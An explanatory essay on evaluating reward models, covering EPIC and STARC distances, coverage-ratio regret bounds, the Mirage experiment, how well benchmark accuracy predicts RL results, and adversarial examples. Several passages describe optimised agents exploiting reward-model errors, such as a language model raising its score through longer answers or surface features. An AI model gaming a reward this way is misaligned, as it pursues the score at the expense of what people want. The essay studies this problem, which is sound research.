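Suppose a machine has two buttons, and pressing either one lights a green or a red lamp with equal probability. Two reward functions both give 1,000 for green and −1,000 for red, but one adds 1 for pressing the left button and the other adds 1 for pressing the right. Their EPIC distance is about 0.0005. Yet the agent can control only which button it presses, and the two functions rank the buttons in opposite order, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. A STARC metric averages each reward over the two lamp colours before comparing the functions, and gives the maximum distance.

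This doesn't contradict the regret bound for EPIC, which is relative to the size of the reward function, including the thousands that the agent can't affect. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with what the agent could have gained or lost. That comparison is more informative when the environment is known. But if someone rewires the machine so that the buttons control the lamps, the two functions agree about nearly everything that matters, which is consistent with their EPIC distance. A STARC distance calculated before the rewiring would no longer apply.

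### A test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how closely the distances follow regret. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and pairs of random reward functions for each. They also blended the two functions in each pair in 16 steps to get closer pairs, since most random pairs are far apart. For all 49,152 pairs, they computed each distance and the regret of optimal policies as a share of the range, averaged over both directions. The table lists the correlation between distance and regret when they used ordinary length both to normalise and to measure.

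| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Ordinary numerical distance | 0.304 |
| Normalised, but not canonicalised | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |

Much of the improvement comes from removing differences of scale. Without normalisation, VAL had a correlation of 0.146, worse than ordinary distance. The choice of norm also mattered. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. EPIC reached 0.830 with absolute values weighted by each transition's probability, but fell to 0.052 with an unsuitable pair of norms.

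The reward functions in this test differ by random amounts on most transitions. A trained reward model might instead be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. The test provides little evidence about how well any of these distances would detect that kind of error.

### What a small STARC distance guarantees

Soundness requires only that some constant U exists. U depends on the environment and the norms, and may be so large that the guarantee is useless for any distance developers could achieve.

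Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among a million options. Half have a true reward of 1 and half have −1. The reward model scores every option correctly except one of the bad ones, which it scores as 2. An agent that maximises the model's score picks that option every time, so it gets the worst possible return and the regret is 100% of the range. But the STARC distance, with ordinary length as the norm, is only about 0.003. With 100 million options it would be 0.0003, and the regret would still be 100%. This is consistent with the theorem, because U must be at least 333 with a million options and 3,333 with 100 million.

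The constant U doesn't grow with the number of options if we instead normalise by the range between the best and worst return and measure distance by the largest difference on any single transition. If the normalised rewards differ by at most d per step, returns differ by at most d/(1 − γ). Errors in both directions can add up, so the regret is at most twice that, and U = 2/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, U is 200, and guaranteeing a regret below 10% of the range requires a distance below 0.0005. In the example with a million options, the distance is about 0.012, so the bound on regret is more than 200% of the range and doesn't falsely imply that the reward model is safe. But this distance depends on the single worst error, which a sample of transitions will probably miss.

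The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions. STARC distances can be estimated by sampling in continuous environments, but the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, and estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a potential-shaped copy, although the actual distance is 0. They suspect that the calculation turns all sampling noise into positive distance. The estimates did put the reward functions in the expected order, with the shaped copy closest to the true reward and its negative furthest away, so they are good enough to compare reward models but not to guarantee anything about a particular one.

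All of these calculations need the true reward, which developers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models built with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since several methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a wrong one. A cluster is weaker evidence if the models are likely to make the same mistake, for example because none of their training data included collisions.

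Even a valid guarantee limits regret only as a share of the range. If the range includes catastrophes, it may be a thousand times as large as the difference between an excellent outcome and a mediocre one, so a regret of 0.1% of the range could mean getting the mediocre outcome instead of the excellent one. Conversely, an agent that can only choose the colour of a button may lose 100% of the range without doing any harm.

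### When the environment changes

Gleave and colleagues give a small example of how the effect of a reward model's error depends on the environment. An agent can reach three states, and people prefer A to B and B to C. The reward model has learned the order A, C, B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there, so training would not expose the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

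The STARC distance reflects the error even while A is available, because it compares the ranking of all policies and not only the best one. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and the model swaps the last two, the distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Without A, the model ranks the remaining states in exactly the reverse order, so the distance rises to 2 and the regret rises from zero to the whole range.

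Developers who know the new environment can recompute the distance for it. If they don't know it, they need a distance that covers environments they haven't seen, which EPIC was designed to provide. No such distance can also be complete. Gleave and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same return, so the regret is zero however much the reward functions differ.

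### Later work and language models

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the main distances for evaluating reward models. Having rewards for only a small part of all transitions distorts the averages in EPIC and DARD. Nyanhongo and colleagues compensate by adding further averages to the canonical form in their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance. They avoid STARC because it needs value functions, and estimating those can take as much computation as training a policy.

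*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to evaluate reward models that score images of a robot's progress. Fine-tuning brought these models closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

But a smaller EPIC distance does not always mean a better agent. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots as code and revised them after seeing how the trained agents performed. On one set of manipulation tasks, their EPIC distance to the benchmark's own reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. Yet the distance had almost no relation to the agents' benchmark scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on a set of movement tasks. If smaller distances had reliably meant better agents, both correlations would have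 been clearly negative.

This is consistent with the regret bounds, which apply to optimal policies and constrain regret little at distances this large. An EPIC distance of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.82 between canonical rewards. A trained agent's score also depends on how easy a reward function is to learn from, and potential shaping can change that without changing the distance. The experiment measured distance on transitions from a competent policy, so it would have missed errors in states the policy avoids.

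Researchers do not yet appear to have developed a distance like EPIC or STARC for language models, but they have identified one of the differences it would have to ignore. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding a separate constant for each prompt to a reward model's scores changes neither its Bradley-Terry loss nor its ranking of responses to the same prompt. If the prompt is treated as the starting state and the response as the action, this constant plays the same part as the potential of the starting state. A distance could remove it by subtracting each prompt's average score. That would be a mistake if the system also compares responses to different prompts, because the constant then affects which response scores higher.

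Finding a true reward to compare with is harder. A robotics benchmark comes with a reward function that researchers can evaluate on any transition, but they know the true reward for an essay or a piece of advice only if someone has judged it carefully.

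## Does a low error on test data limit the harm at the optimum?

People can judge only a sample of outcomes, so developers usually know only a reward model's average error on that sample. A low average error limits regret if the optimised agent's behaviour roughly matches the sample. The coverage ratio measures the mismatch as the largest factor by which the agent's policy visits any state more often than that state appears in the coverage distribution, from which the test data come.

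### The coverage bound

Suppose true rewards and scores both lie between 0 and 1, and a policy π ends in state s with probability π(s). Let D(s) be the probability of s in the test data, and let ε be the average size of the model's error there. If π(s) is at most C × D(s) for every state, the average error over the states where the policy ends is at most Cε, because each state's error counts at most C times as much as it did in the test. The policy's true return J_R and its score J_M therefore differ by at most Cε.

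If this is so for both the truly best policy π* and the model's favourite π̂, then

J_R(π*) ≤ J_M(π*) + Cε
≤ J_M(π̂) + Cε
≤ J_R(π̂) + 2Cε.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher score than π̂. The regret is therefore at most 2Cε.

With an average error of 0.001 and a coverage ratio of 10, the regret is at most 0.02. With a ratio of 1,000, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 at that ratio, developers would need an average error below 0.00005.

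A single bad score can cause nearly the worst loss possible. Suppose one state has a probability of 0.001 in the test data and a true reward of 0, but the model gives it a score of 1. The model scores every other state correctly, and the best of them has a true reward of 0.99. The average error is 0.001. The agent goes to the overrated state every time, which makes the coverage ratio 1,000 and the regret 0.99. In a test of 1,000 comparisons between randomly drawn states, about two would include the overrated state. The model would get only those wrong, for an accuracy of about 99.8%. The chance that no comparison includes it, which would make the accuracy 100%, is about one in seven.

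Developers can't calculate the coverage ratio from the test data, because it depends on what the agent does after optimisation, but for some methods they can limit it. A language model that writes 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score can make no answer more than 16 times as likely as before. If the average error on its ordinary answers is 0.001, it loses at most 0.032 on average compared with choosing among the same answers by true reward. Further training has no such limit. If it doubles the probability of each of ten successive words, that passage becomes 1,024 times as likely. A planning agent that heads for a state absent from the coverage distribution has an infinite coverage ratio.

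### EPIC's regret bound

The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC, their distance between reward functions, has the same structure. For an agent that takes many steps,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ d / (1 − γ),

where d is the EPIC distance between the true reward and the reward model. The constant K is a coverage ratio for transitions. At no time step may either of the two optimal policies make a transition with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the possible loss over all steps, and ‖R‖, the root mean square of the true reward, restores the scale that EPIC ignores. The proof first obtains a regret of at most 2Kε/(1 − γ) from an average error of ε, which is the coverage bound summed over time. The remaining factor of 8 comes from converting EPIC distances into average errors.

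If developers know nothing about the optimal policies, they can give every transition the same weight. A transition consists of a state, an action and a next state, so with |S| states and |A| actions there are |S|²|A| transitions, each with a weight of 1/(|S|²|A|). An optimal policy may always make the same transition, so K can be as large as |S|²|A|.

For example, suppose an agent on a grid of 100 squares can move in four directions or stay put, and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends on a goal square. K can then be 50,000, and ‖R‖ is 0.1. To guarantee that the regret is below a tenth of the highest conceivable return, the EPIC distance has to be below about 0.000001. Leaving out impossible transitions reduces K to at most 500 and raises the permitted distance to about 0.0001. The best reward models that Gleave and colleagues trained in a simulated maze had distances of about 0.03,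 and agents trained on them did well. So the bound is far too strict for those models, but nobody could have known that from the distance alone.

### The Mirage experiment

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function, Mirage, to defeat their own method. In the maze, an agent has to steer a small mass around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. This state is far from the starting point, on the other side of the wall and away from the best route to the goal.

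They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions. These came from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with a 5% probability at each step. They then trained new agents on each reward, with nine runs for each, and scored them with the true reward. A return closer to zero is better. Distances in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

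| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Model fitted to reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Model fitted to preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial model, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial model, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
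| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. On random data, Mirage is still closer to the true reward than any of the learned models. The model fitted to preferences is four times as far away there, yet an agent trained on it does almost as well as one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst model in the table. The preference model has larger errors on ordinary transitions, but evidently none that leads the agent away from the goal.

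The random data did contain a sign of the problem. The 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance runs from 3.5 to 35.2, whereas the preference model's runs only from 68.3 to 69.1. We would expect such a wide interval if the estimate depended on a few runs that happened to come near the mirage. A developer who saw it might collect more data, but on the expert's data the interval was narrow and close to zero.

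The mixture exposed Mirage because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones made it stray from the route. But Gleave and colleagues got the expert by training an agent on the true reward, which developers who have only a reward model can't do. Sampling broadly wasn't enough to expose Mirage either. When the researchers drew positions and velocities independently from a normal distribution, which produces many impossible transitions, Mirage's distance was 0.06 and the preference model's was 433. Mirage also looked better than the preference model in three other deliberately poor distributions, including one that confined the agent to a tiny square away from the goal.

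The adversarial models failed even though nobody designed them to. They learn a reward from demonstrations while training an agent alongside it. Those agents did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first agents made but not on those that new agents tried. In this case EPIC indicated a problem on all three distributions, but watching the first agents would not have revealed it.

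### Should every state count equally?

One response to Mirage is to stop weighting states by how often anyone visits them. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which explains geometrically why true reward can fall as a proxy rises. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy is a point in a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions. If that angle is below 90 degrees, an agent that climbs the proxy from inside the solid also gains true reward. When the agent hits a face of the solid, it must turn to follow that face, and after some of these turns the true reward falls. This is less likely when the angle is smaller.

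Readers of the accompanying blog post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), disagreed about whether such an angle captures the problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". He agreed that maximising a proxy does little harm if its errors are small everywhere, but argued that in the familiar examples the proxy isn't even roughly right once behaviour changes. When Soviet factories had to meet a target for the number of nails, they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and the count no longer approximated what the planners wanted.

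One of the paper's authors replied that the disagreement depends on how we measure the distance between rewards. Two rewards may seem close when we weight states by how often people ordinarily encounter them, but be far apart when all states count equally. As the agent optimises, it leaves the ordinary states, and the rewards no longer seem close. On this view, many examples of Goodhart's law involve a proxy that was never close in the paper's sense.

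Another commenter found uniform weights strange, because two rewards could have a tiny angle between them by agreeing on a vast number of improbable states while disagreeing on the few that occur. The author replied that uniform weights encode generalisation, since they require the rewards to be similar across most states, but conceded that many of the quantities in the theory are hard to estimate.

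Uniform weights reveal a proxy that fails over a large region, as the nail target did, even if nobody has visited that region yet, but they don't reveal an isolated error. In the earlier example, where one option in a million is badly overrated, the angle between the two rewards is less than a fifth of a degree, yet the regret is still total. Uniform weighting limits the coverage ratio only to the number of state-action pairs, which in any realistic environment is far too large for the coverage bound to be useful.

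### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers of language models mostly compare reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, has prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well RewardBench accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

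The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 when the language model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the proxies by accuracy gives exactly the right order. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The lower figure for PPO fits the coverage bound, since PPO has no built-in limit on the coverage ratio. The gap was larger on mathematics prompts, where the correlation between accuracy and the results was 0.61 for picking the best answer and 0.15 for PPO.

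Which test responses were most informative also depended on how hard the method optimises. For PPO, a reward model's accuracy predicted results best when it was measured on telling high-ranking responses from middling ones. Accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones was more useful for picking the best answer. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the language model further towards highly ranked responses, so errors among those matter more.

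Flipping labels at random probably spreads errors over all kinds of responses. Reward models that differ in more systematic ways may be harder to compare, and later studies, such as *R-Align* and *Personalized RewardBench* (both 2026), have found weaker correlations. *R-Align* examined reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of language models trained with these reward models. On one of the benchmarks, a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. But all the reward models had an accuracy between 73% and 76% on that benchmark, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation even for a good measure.

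*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user would prefer. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking when used to pick the best answer, and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The correlations for two older benchmarks adapted to the same purpose were between 0.03 and 0.14.

Training a language model with a reward model can reveal flaws that test accuracy misses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that RewardBench scores were a reasonable guide overall, but that a higher score didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The language model increased its reward mainly by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while its answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.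 Comparisons between ordinary answers may not reveal how far a reward model will keep rewarding extra length once training has made the answers unusually long.

### Accurate models that teach slowly

Accuracy can also fail as a predictor because training can be slow even when the optimum is good. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow if the scores a reward model gives to the answers a language model is likely to write have low variance. Suppose one reward model gives two equally likely answers scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers the same way, but the variance is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it is about 12 times as long with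 the second model.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models, each on a different mix of comparisons between answers from the language model they were about to train and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by other models. A sixth reward model ranked all answers perfectly, but its scores were squeezed together.

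| Comparisons from the language model itself | Variance of scores | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the perfectly accurate model with rewards squeezed into a narrow range, which Razin and colleagues included to make their point. During the first passes, training on some of the imperfect models raised the true reward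 faster than training on the true reward itself.

These results concern the speed of training, not the harm at the optimum. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly has the right optimum, even if training approaches it slowly. Razin and colleagues note that such a model is also always the best choice for picking one answer out of several. With an imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell when training continued for long enough. A benchmark that predicts the results of short training runs may therefore favour a different reward model from a benchmark that predicts the results of long ones.

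The experiment also supports the concern about coverage. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but less accurate on the language model's own answers worked poorly for training, and true reward tended to fall as the score rose. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in testing on answers from the model being optimised. That may be because they varied only the amount of label noise, whereas Razin and colleagues varied which answers the reward models had learned from.

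The best reward model can also differ from one language model to another. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and no single reward model gave the largest gain in true reward for all of them. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training on it produced the largest gain in its own reward, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

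### Errors that training never reaches

An answer that the reward model overrates does little harm if training never makes it likely. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified language model with a single prompt. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, change an answer's probability in proportion to how probable it already is. If a reward model is wrong only about answers that are improbable enough at the start, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. This holds even if every possible answer contributes to each update, so it doesn't depend on those answers happening not to be sampled.

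How improbable is enough depends on the length of training. Let δ be the largest difference we will accept between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of answers, and let Δ be the largest error in the scores. The theorem requires the badly scored answers to have a total initial probability of at most

2δ / (Δ e^(10B²T)),

where T is the training time and B measures the size of the numerical features that represent the answers. For δ = 0.01, B = 1 and the largest possible error of 2, the limit is about one in 2 million at T = 1 and one in 50 billion at T = 2. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so less rare errors could be harmless too. Still, the guarantee covers only a fixed training time. It doesn't extend to an agent that keeps optimising until its score can rise no further, or to a planner that can find an overrated state without first having visited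 it by chance.

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to build versions of benchmark accuracy that weight each error by how much it should disturb training. For example, errors on answers that score below the language model's average get little weight, because training usually makes such answers less likely anyway. Some errors even help, because giving a low score to a mediocre but common answer can keep the language model from settling on that answer before it finds a better one. In experiments with three families of language models, the new measures usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

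## Does it help if the reward-maximising states lie near the desired ones?

The state that a reward model wrongly ranks first may still be very similar to the one people wanted. Whether this similarity limits the harm depends on how fast the true reward changes between nearby states, which in turn depends on how we measure distance.

### When a short distance limits the loss

Suppose the true reward never changes by more than L per unit of distance:

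|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y).

Suppose the true reward R is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance between states. If x* is the best state and x̂ is the state the reward model scores highest, the regret R(x*) − R(x̂) is at most L times the distance between them. Say comfort falls by at most 0.05 for each degree that a room is too warm or too cold. If people prefer 70°F and the reward model ranks 72°F first, they lose at most 0.1. For a given L, the bound depends only on how far the agent ends up from the best state, not on the size of the model's errors.

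Smoothness also solves a problem with the coverage ratio. In a continuous space, an optimal policy may always pass through the same points, and a uniform coverage distribution gives any single point a probability of zero, which makes the coverage ratio infinite. Gleave and colleagues note that changing the rewards at those points could then cause any amount of regret without changing the EPIC distance. To rule this out, they assume that both reward functions are L-Lipschitz. The difference between the two functions can then change by at most 2L per unit of distance, so a large error at one point means there are also errors at nearby points.

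Their regret bound for continuous spaces uses a version of the Wasserstein distance instead of the coverage ratio. The ordinary Wasserstein distance treats a probability distribution as a heap of sand and finds the least average distance we have to move the sand to turn one heap into another. The relaxed version, W_α, lets each place receive up to α times the probability it has in the coverage distribution, which can shorten the journey. The average error over the transitions a policy makes is then at most

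α × (average error on the coverage distribution) + 2L × W_α.

With an average test error of 0.001, α = 10, L = 0.5 and W_α = 0.02, the result is 0.03. For an agent that takes one step, the regret is at most twice that, or 0.06. For an agent that takes many steps, Gleave and colleagues proved that

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 16 ‖R‖ × [ αd/(1 − γ) + L × (B₀ + γB₁ + γ²B₂ + …) ],

where d is the EPIC distance. B₀, B₁ and so on measure how far the optimal policies stray from the coverage distribution at each step. Each is the larger of the relaxed Wasserstein distances for the two policies.

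The second term doesn't shrink with the EPIC distance, so the bound seems to allow some regret even at a distance of zero. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret still goes to zero as the distance does if the space is bounded, the coverage distribution has some minimum density everywhere and the policies don't concentrate on single points. They argue that a smooth error that is large at one point must also be fairly large throughout a ball around it, and the whole ball adds to the average error.

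How much the smoothness assumption helps depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1, the test samples them uniformly, and the error is 1 at the centre and falls by 2 per unit of distance until it reaches zero. In two dimensions the average error is 0.26, which any test would detect. In ten dimensions it is 0.0002, and in 100 dimensions it is about 10⁻⁷². Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, so assuming smoothness doesn't help us find such an error by testing random states.

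### Far but harmless, near but ruinous

A large distance between the two optima doesn't have to be costly, since a reward model that errs by at most ε everywhere has a regret of at most 2ε wherever its optimum lies. To limit the distance as well, we have to assume that the true reward falls quickly enough around its peak:

R(x) ≤ R(x*) − (m/2) × d(x, x*)².

The number m is the curvature, which is high for a sharp peak and low for a broad one. At x̂ the true reward is at least (m/2)d² below the best, but it can't be more than 2ε below. So (m/2)d² ≤ 2ε, and therefore

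d ≤ 2√(ε/m).

With ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.02 whatever the curvature m. The distance is at most 0.2 if m = 1, but it can reach 20 if m = 0.0001. For example, if people hardly care where in a park a new bench stands, an agent could put it 20 metres from the ideal spot with a regret of only 0.02.

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, an outline of a research problem, uses a smooth case of this kind to show that slightly wrong values needn't lead to disaster. If human values resemble a convex loss function, which is shaped like a bowl, a slight change in its parameters only slightly changes the location and value of its lowest point. The location is stable only if the bowl isn't too flat, as the bench shows. The outline includes a guess that a non-trivial share of the approximations AI systems might learn would lead to catastrophe if strongly optimised, and a non-trivial share to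 a good outcome.

Being close to the desired state doesn't help if the true reward drops sharply between the two states. Suppose the true reward for sending a lorry across a bridge rises with its load and reaches 1 at 10 tonnes. With any heavier load, the bridge collapses and the true reward is 0. A reward model that is correct except for putting the limit at 10.1 tonnes ranks that load highest. The load is only 1% heavier than the best one, but it destroys the bridge. No finite L, the maximum rate at which the true reward changes, can describe a sudden drop, so there is no bound on the loss. If the true reward instead fell from 1 to 0 over a single kilogram, L would be 1,000 per tonne. The bound for a displacement of 0.1 tonnes would then be 100, which is useless because the true reward only ranges from 0 to 1.

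The direction of the error matters too. A model that put the limit at 9.9 tonnes would be off by the same distance but would lose only 0.01. An agent that maximises a score is likely to end up near cliffs, because using more of something often helps until it reaches a limit. A safety margin works for the lorry, since aiming for 9.5 tonnes loses 0.05 and protects against errors of up to half a tonne in the estimated limit. But to add such a margin, developers have to know that there is a cliff and roughly where it is.

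### Which distance between states?

Saying that reward-maximising states are near the desired ones is informative only if we can measure the distance without already knowing the true reward. For that nearness to be reassuring, the true reward must also vary smoothly with the distance. In the table, we test five candidate distance measures against these conditions.

| Distance | States that are close but differ in true reward | States that are far apart but equally good |
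|---|---|---|
| Difference in pixels | Two photos of a junction, one with a red light and one with a green light | A photo and its mirror image |
| Difference in a network's learned features | Images of different things that the network represents alike | Images that differ only in details people ignore |
| Number of edits to a text | "This is safe" and "This is unsafe" | The same advice in different words |
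| Physical rearrangement | A person just before and just after a fatal heart attack | A family equally happy in either of two cities |
| Difference in true reward | None | None |

The last candidate has no counterexamples because it is circular. If we define the distance between two states as the difference in their true rewards, L is 1 and the bound reduces to regret being no larger than itself. Saying that the agent will end up near the best state then only means that the outcome will be good. Defining distance by a list of features people care about, such as health and freedom, would avoid the circularity. But the distance between two worlds that differ only in an unlisted feature would be zero, so a world that lacks one human value might be counted as perfect.

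The other candidates work for some tasks and not for others. Physical distance is fine for the bench, since a few centimetres never matter much, but it is a poor guide to whether a patient is alive. For text, Brian Tomasik gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election on his website, Reducing Suffering. John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received an email that appeared to come from Google. A campaign aide who was asked whether it was genuine replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply was two letters away from the intended one and gave hackers access to the account, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

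Reward models for text can also respond to surface features that people don't value. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined several such features and found that their average correlation was +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but −0.12 with human preferences. An agent that adds more of these features can raise its score while moving away from what people want, even though each edit is small. Further training on pairs in which the altered response was labelled as worse reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%.

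### Images that maximise a classifier's score

Image classifiers are useful for studying this question because people can look at the input that a network scores highest. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) generated such images by calculating how to change the pixels to increase a network's score for a class. With an early network, the image generated for a breed of dog isn't a picture of a dog, but the one for Dalmatians looks more like a Dalmatian than random noise does.

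The maximising state is closer to the desired one than a random state is, but this helps only if a partial likeness has some value, which depends on what the image is for. Someone who wants a decorative pattern might prefer it to noise, but it is no more useful than noise to someone who needs a photo of a dog.

The result also depends on how the search works. *Probing the Probes* (2025) generated images to match a network's internal representation of concepts such as "cat" and "boat". Maximising the match alone often produces fine-grained artefacts that mean nothing to people. Random transformations after each step pulled the image towards the statistics of natural images, and the search then produced exaggerated features clearly related to the concept. A recognisable image may therefore result as much from restrictions on the search as from what the network has learned.

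The artefacts resemble those in adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the region of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For small colour images, which have 3,072 dimensions, each class's region had an effective dimension of about 3,060 in a standard network, compared with only 10 to 20 for natural images of a class. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in almost every direction and includes images that look like noise to people.

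A region with so many dimensions passes close to nearly every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from very low to the maximum. The average between two random images is 512. The team found equally large regions in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The region for a caption of random letters was about as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

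If a reward model's high-scoring regions lie near almost every state, it is not reassuring that they lie near the desired ones, because they lie near undesired ones too. An agent could start almost anywhere, including in a bad state, and reach a top score with a few small changes that do nothing for people.

### Do more robust models give better images?

The usual defence is adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even after small, deliberately misleading changes. There is evidence that this brings the maximising images closer to what people recognise. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reconstructed images from the features of robust versions of CLIP. The reconstructions kept the content of the originals but were sometimes mirrored. Mirroring changes most pixels but not what the image shows, so these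 features are a better measure of distance than pixels.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions that had fewer dimensions and lay further from other images. But even the most robust network confidently accepted vastly more images than people would. The images sampled from its regions began to match human perception only for the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions.

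Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust classifiers on images designed to make their labels differ. Earlier experiments had found that images optimised for robust networks also affected human perception, but they argue that a partial match between the networks and human perception can produce such results. They searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that one classifier would confidently label as, say, a lion and another as a race car. The generator kept the pictures natural enough for people to classify. The search used four robust classifiers and produced 1,008 images, and 60 people chose between the two classifiers' labels.

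People mostly agreed with each other. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, whereas the four classifiers, which the images were designed to make disagree, predicted it 49% to 51% of the time. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so their average had to be 50%, but the results do show that people didn't consistently side with any of the four.

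The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to create the images. On average, they agreed with a participant 67% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. So the classifiers only partly shared people's common view of these images. The images were selected to be difficult, and agreement on ordinary photos would be higher. But an agent that maximises a score also selects unusual cases, and a classifier that is robust to small changes in natural images isn't guaranteed to be right about those cases.

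### Is a near miss always better than a wide one?

A reward model that is nearly right can lead to a worse outcome than one that is completely wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that shows how. Researchers were training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone, using a reward model fitted to human ratings. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that people would rate lowest.

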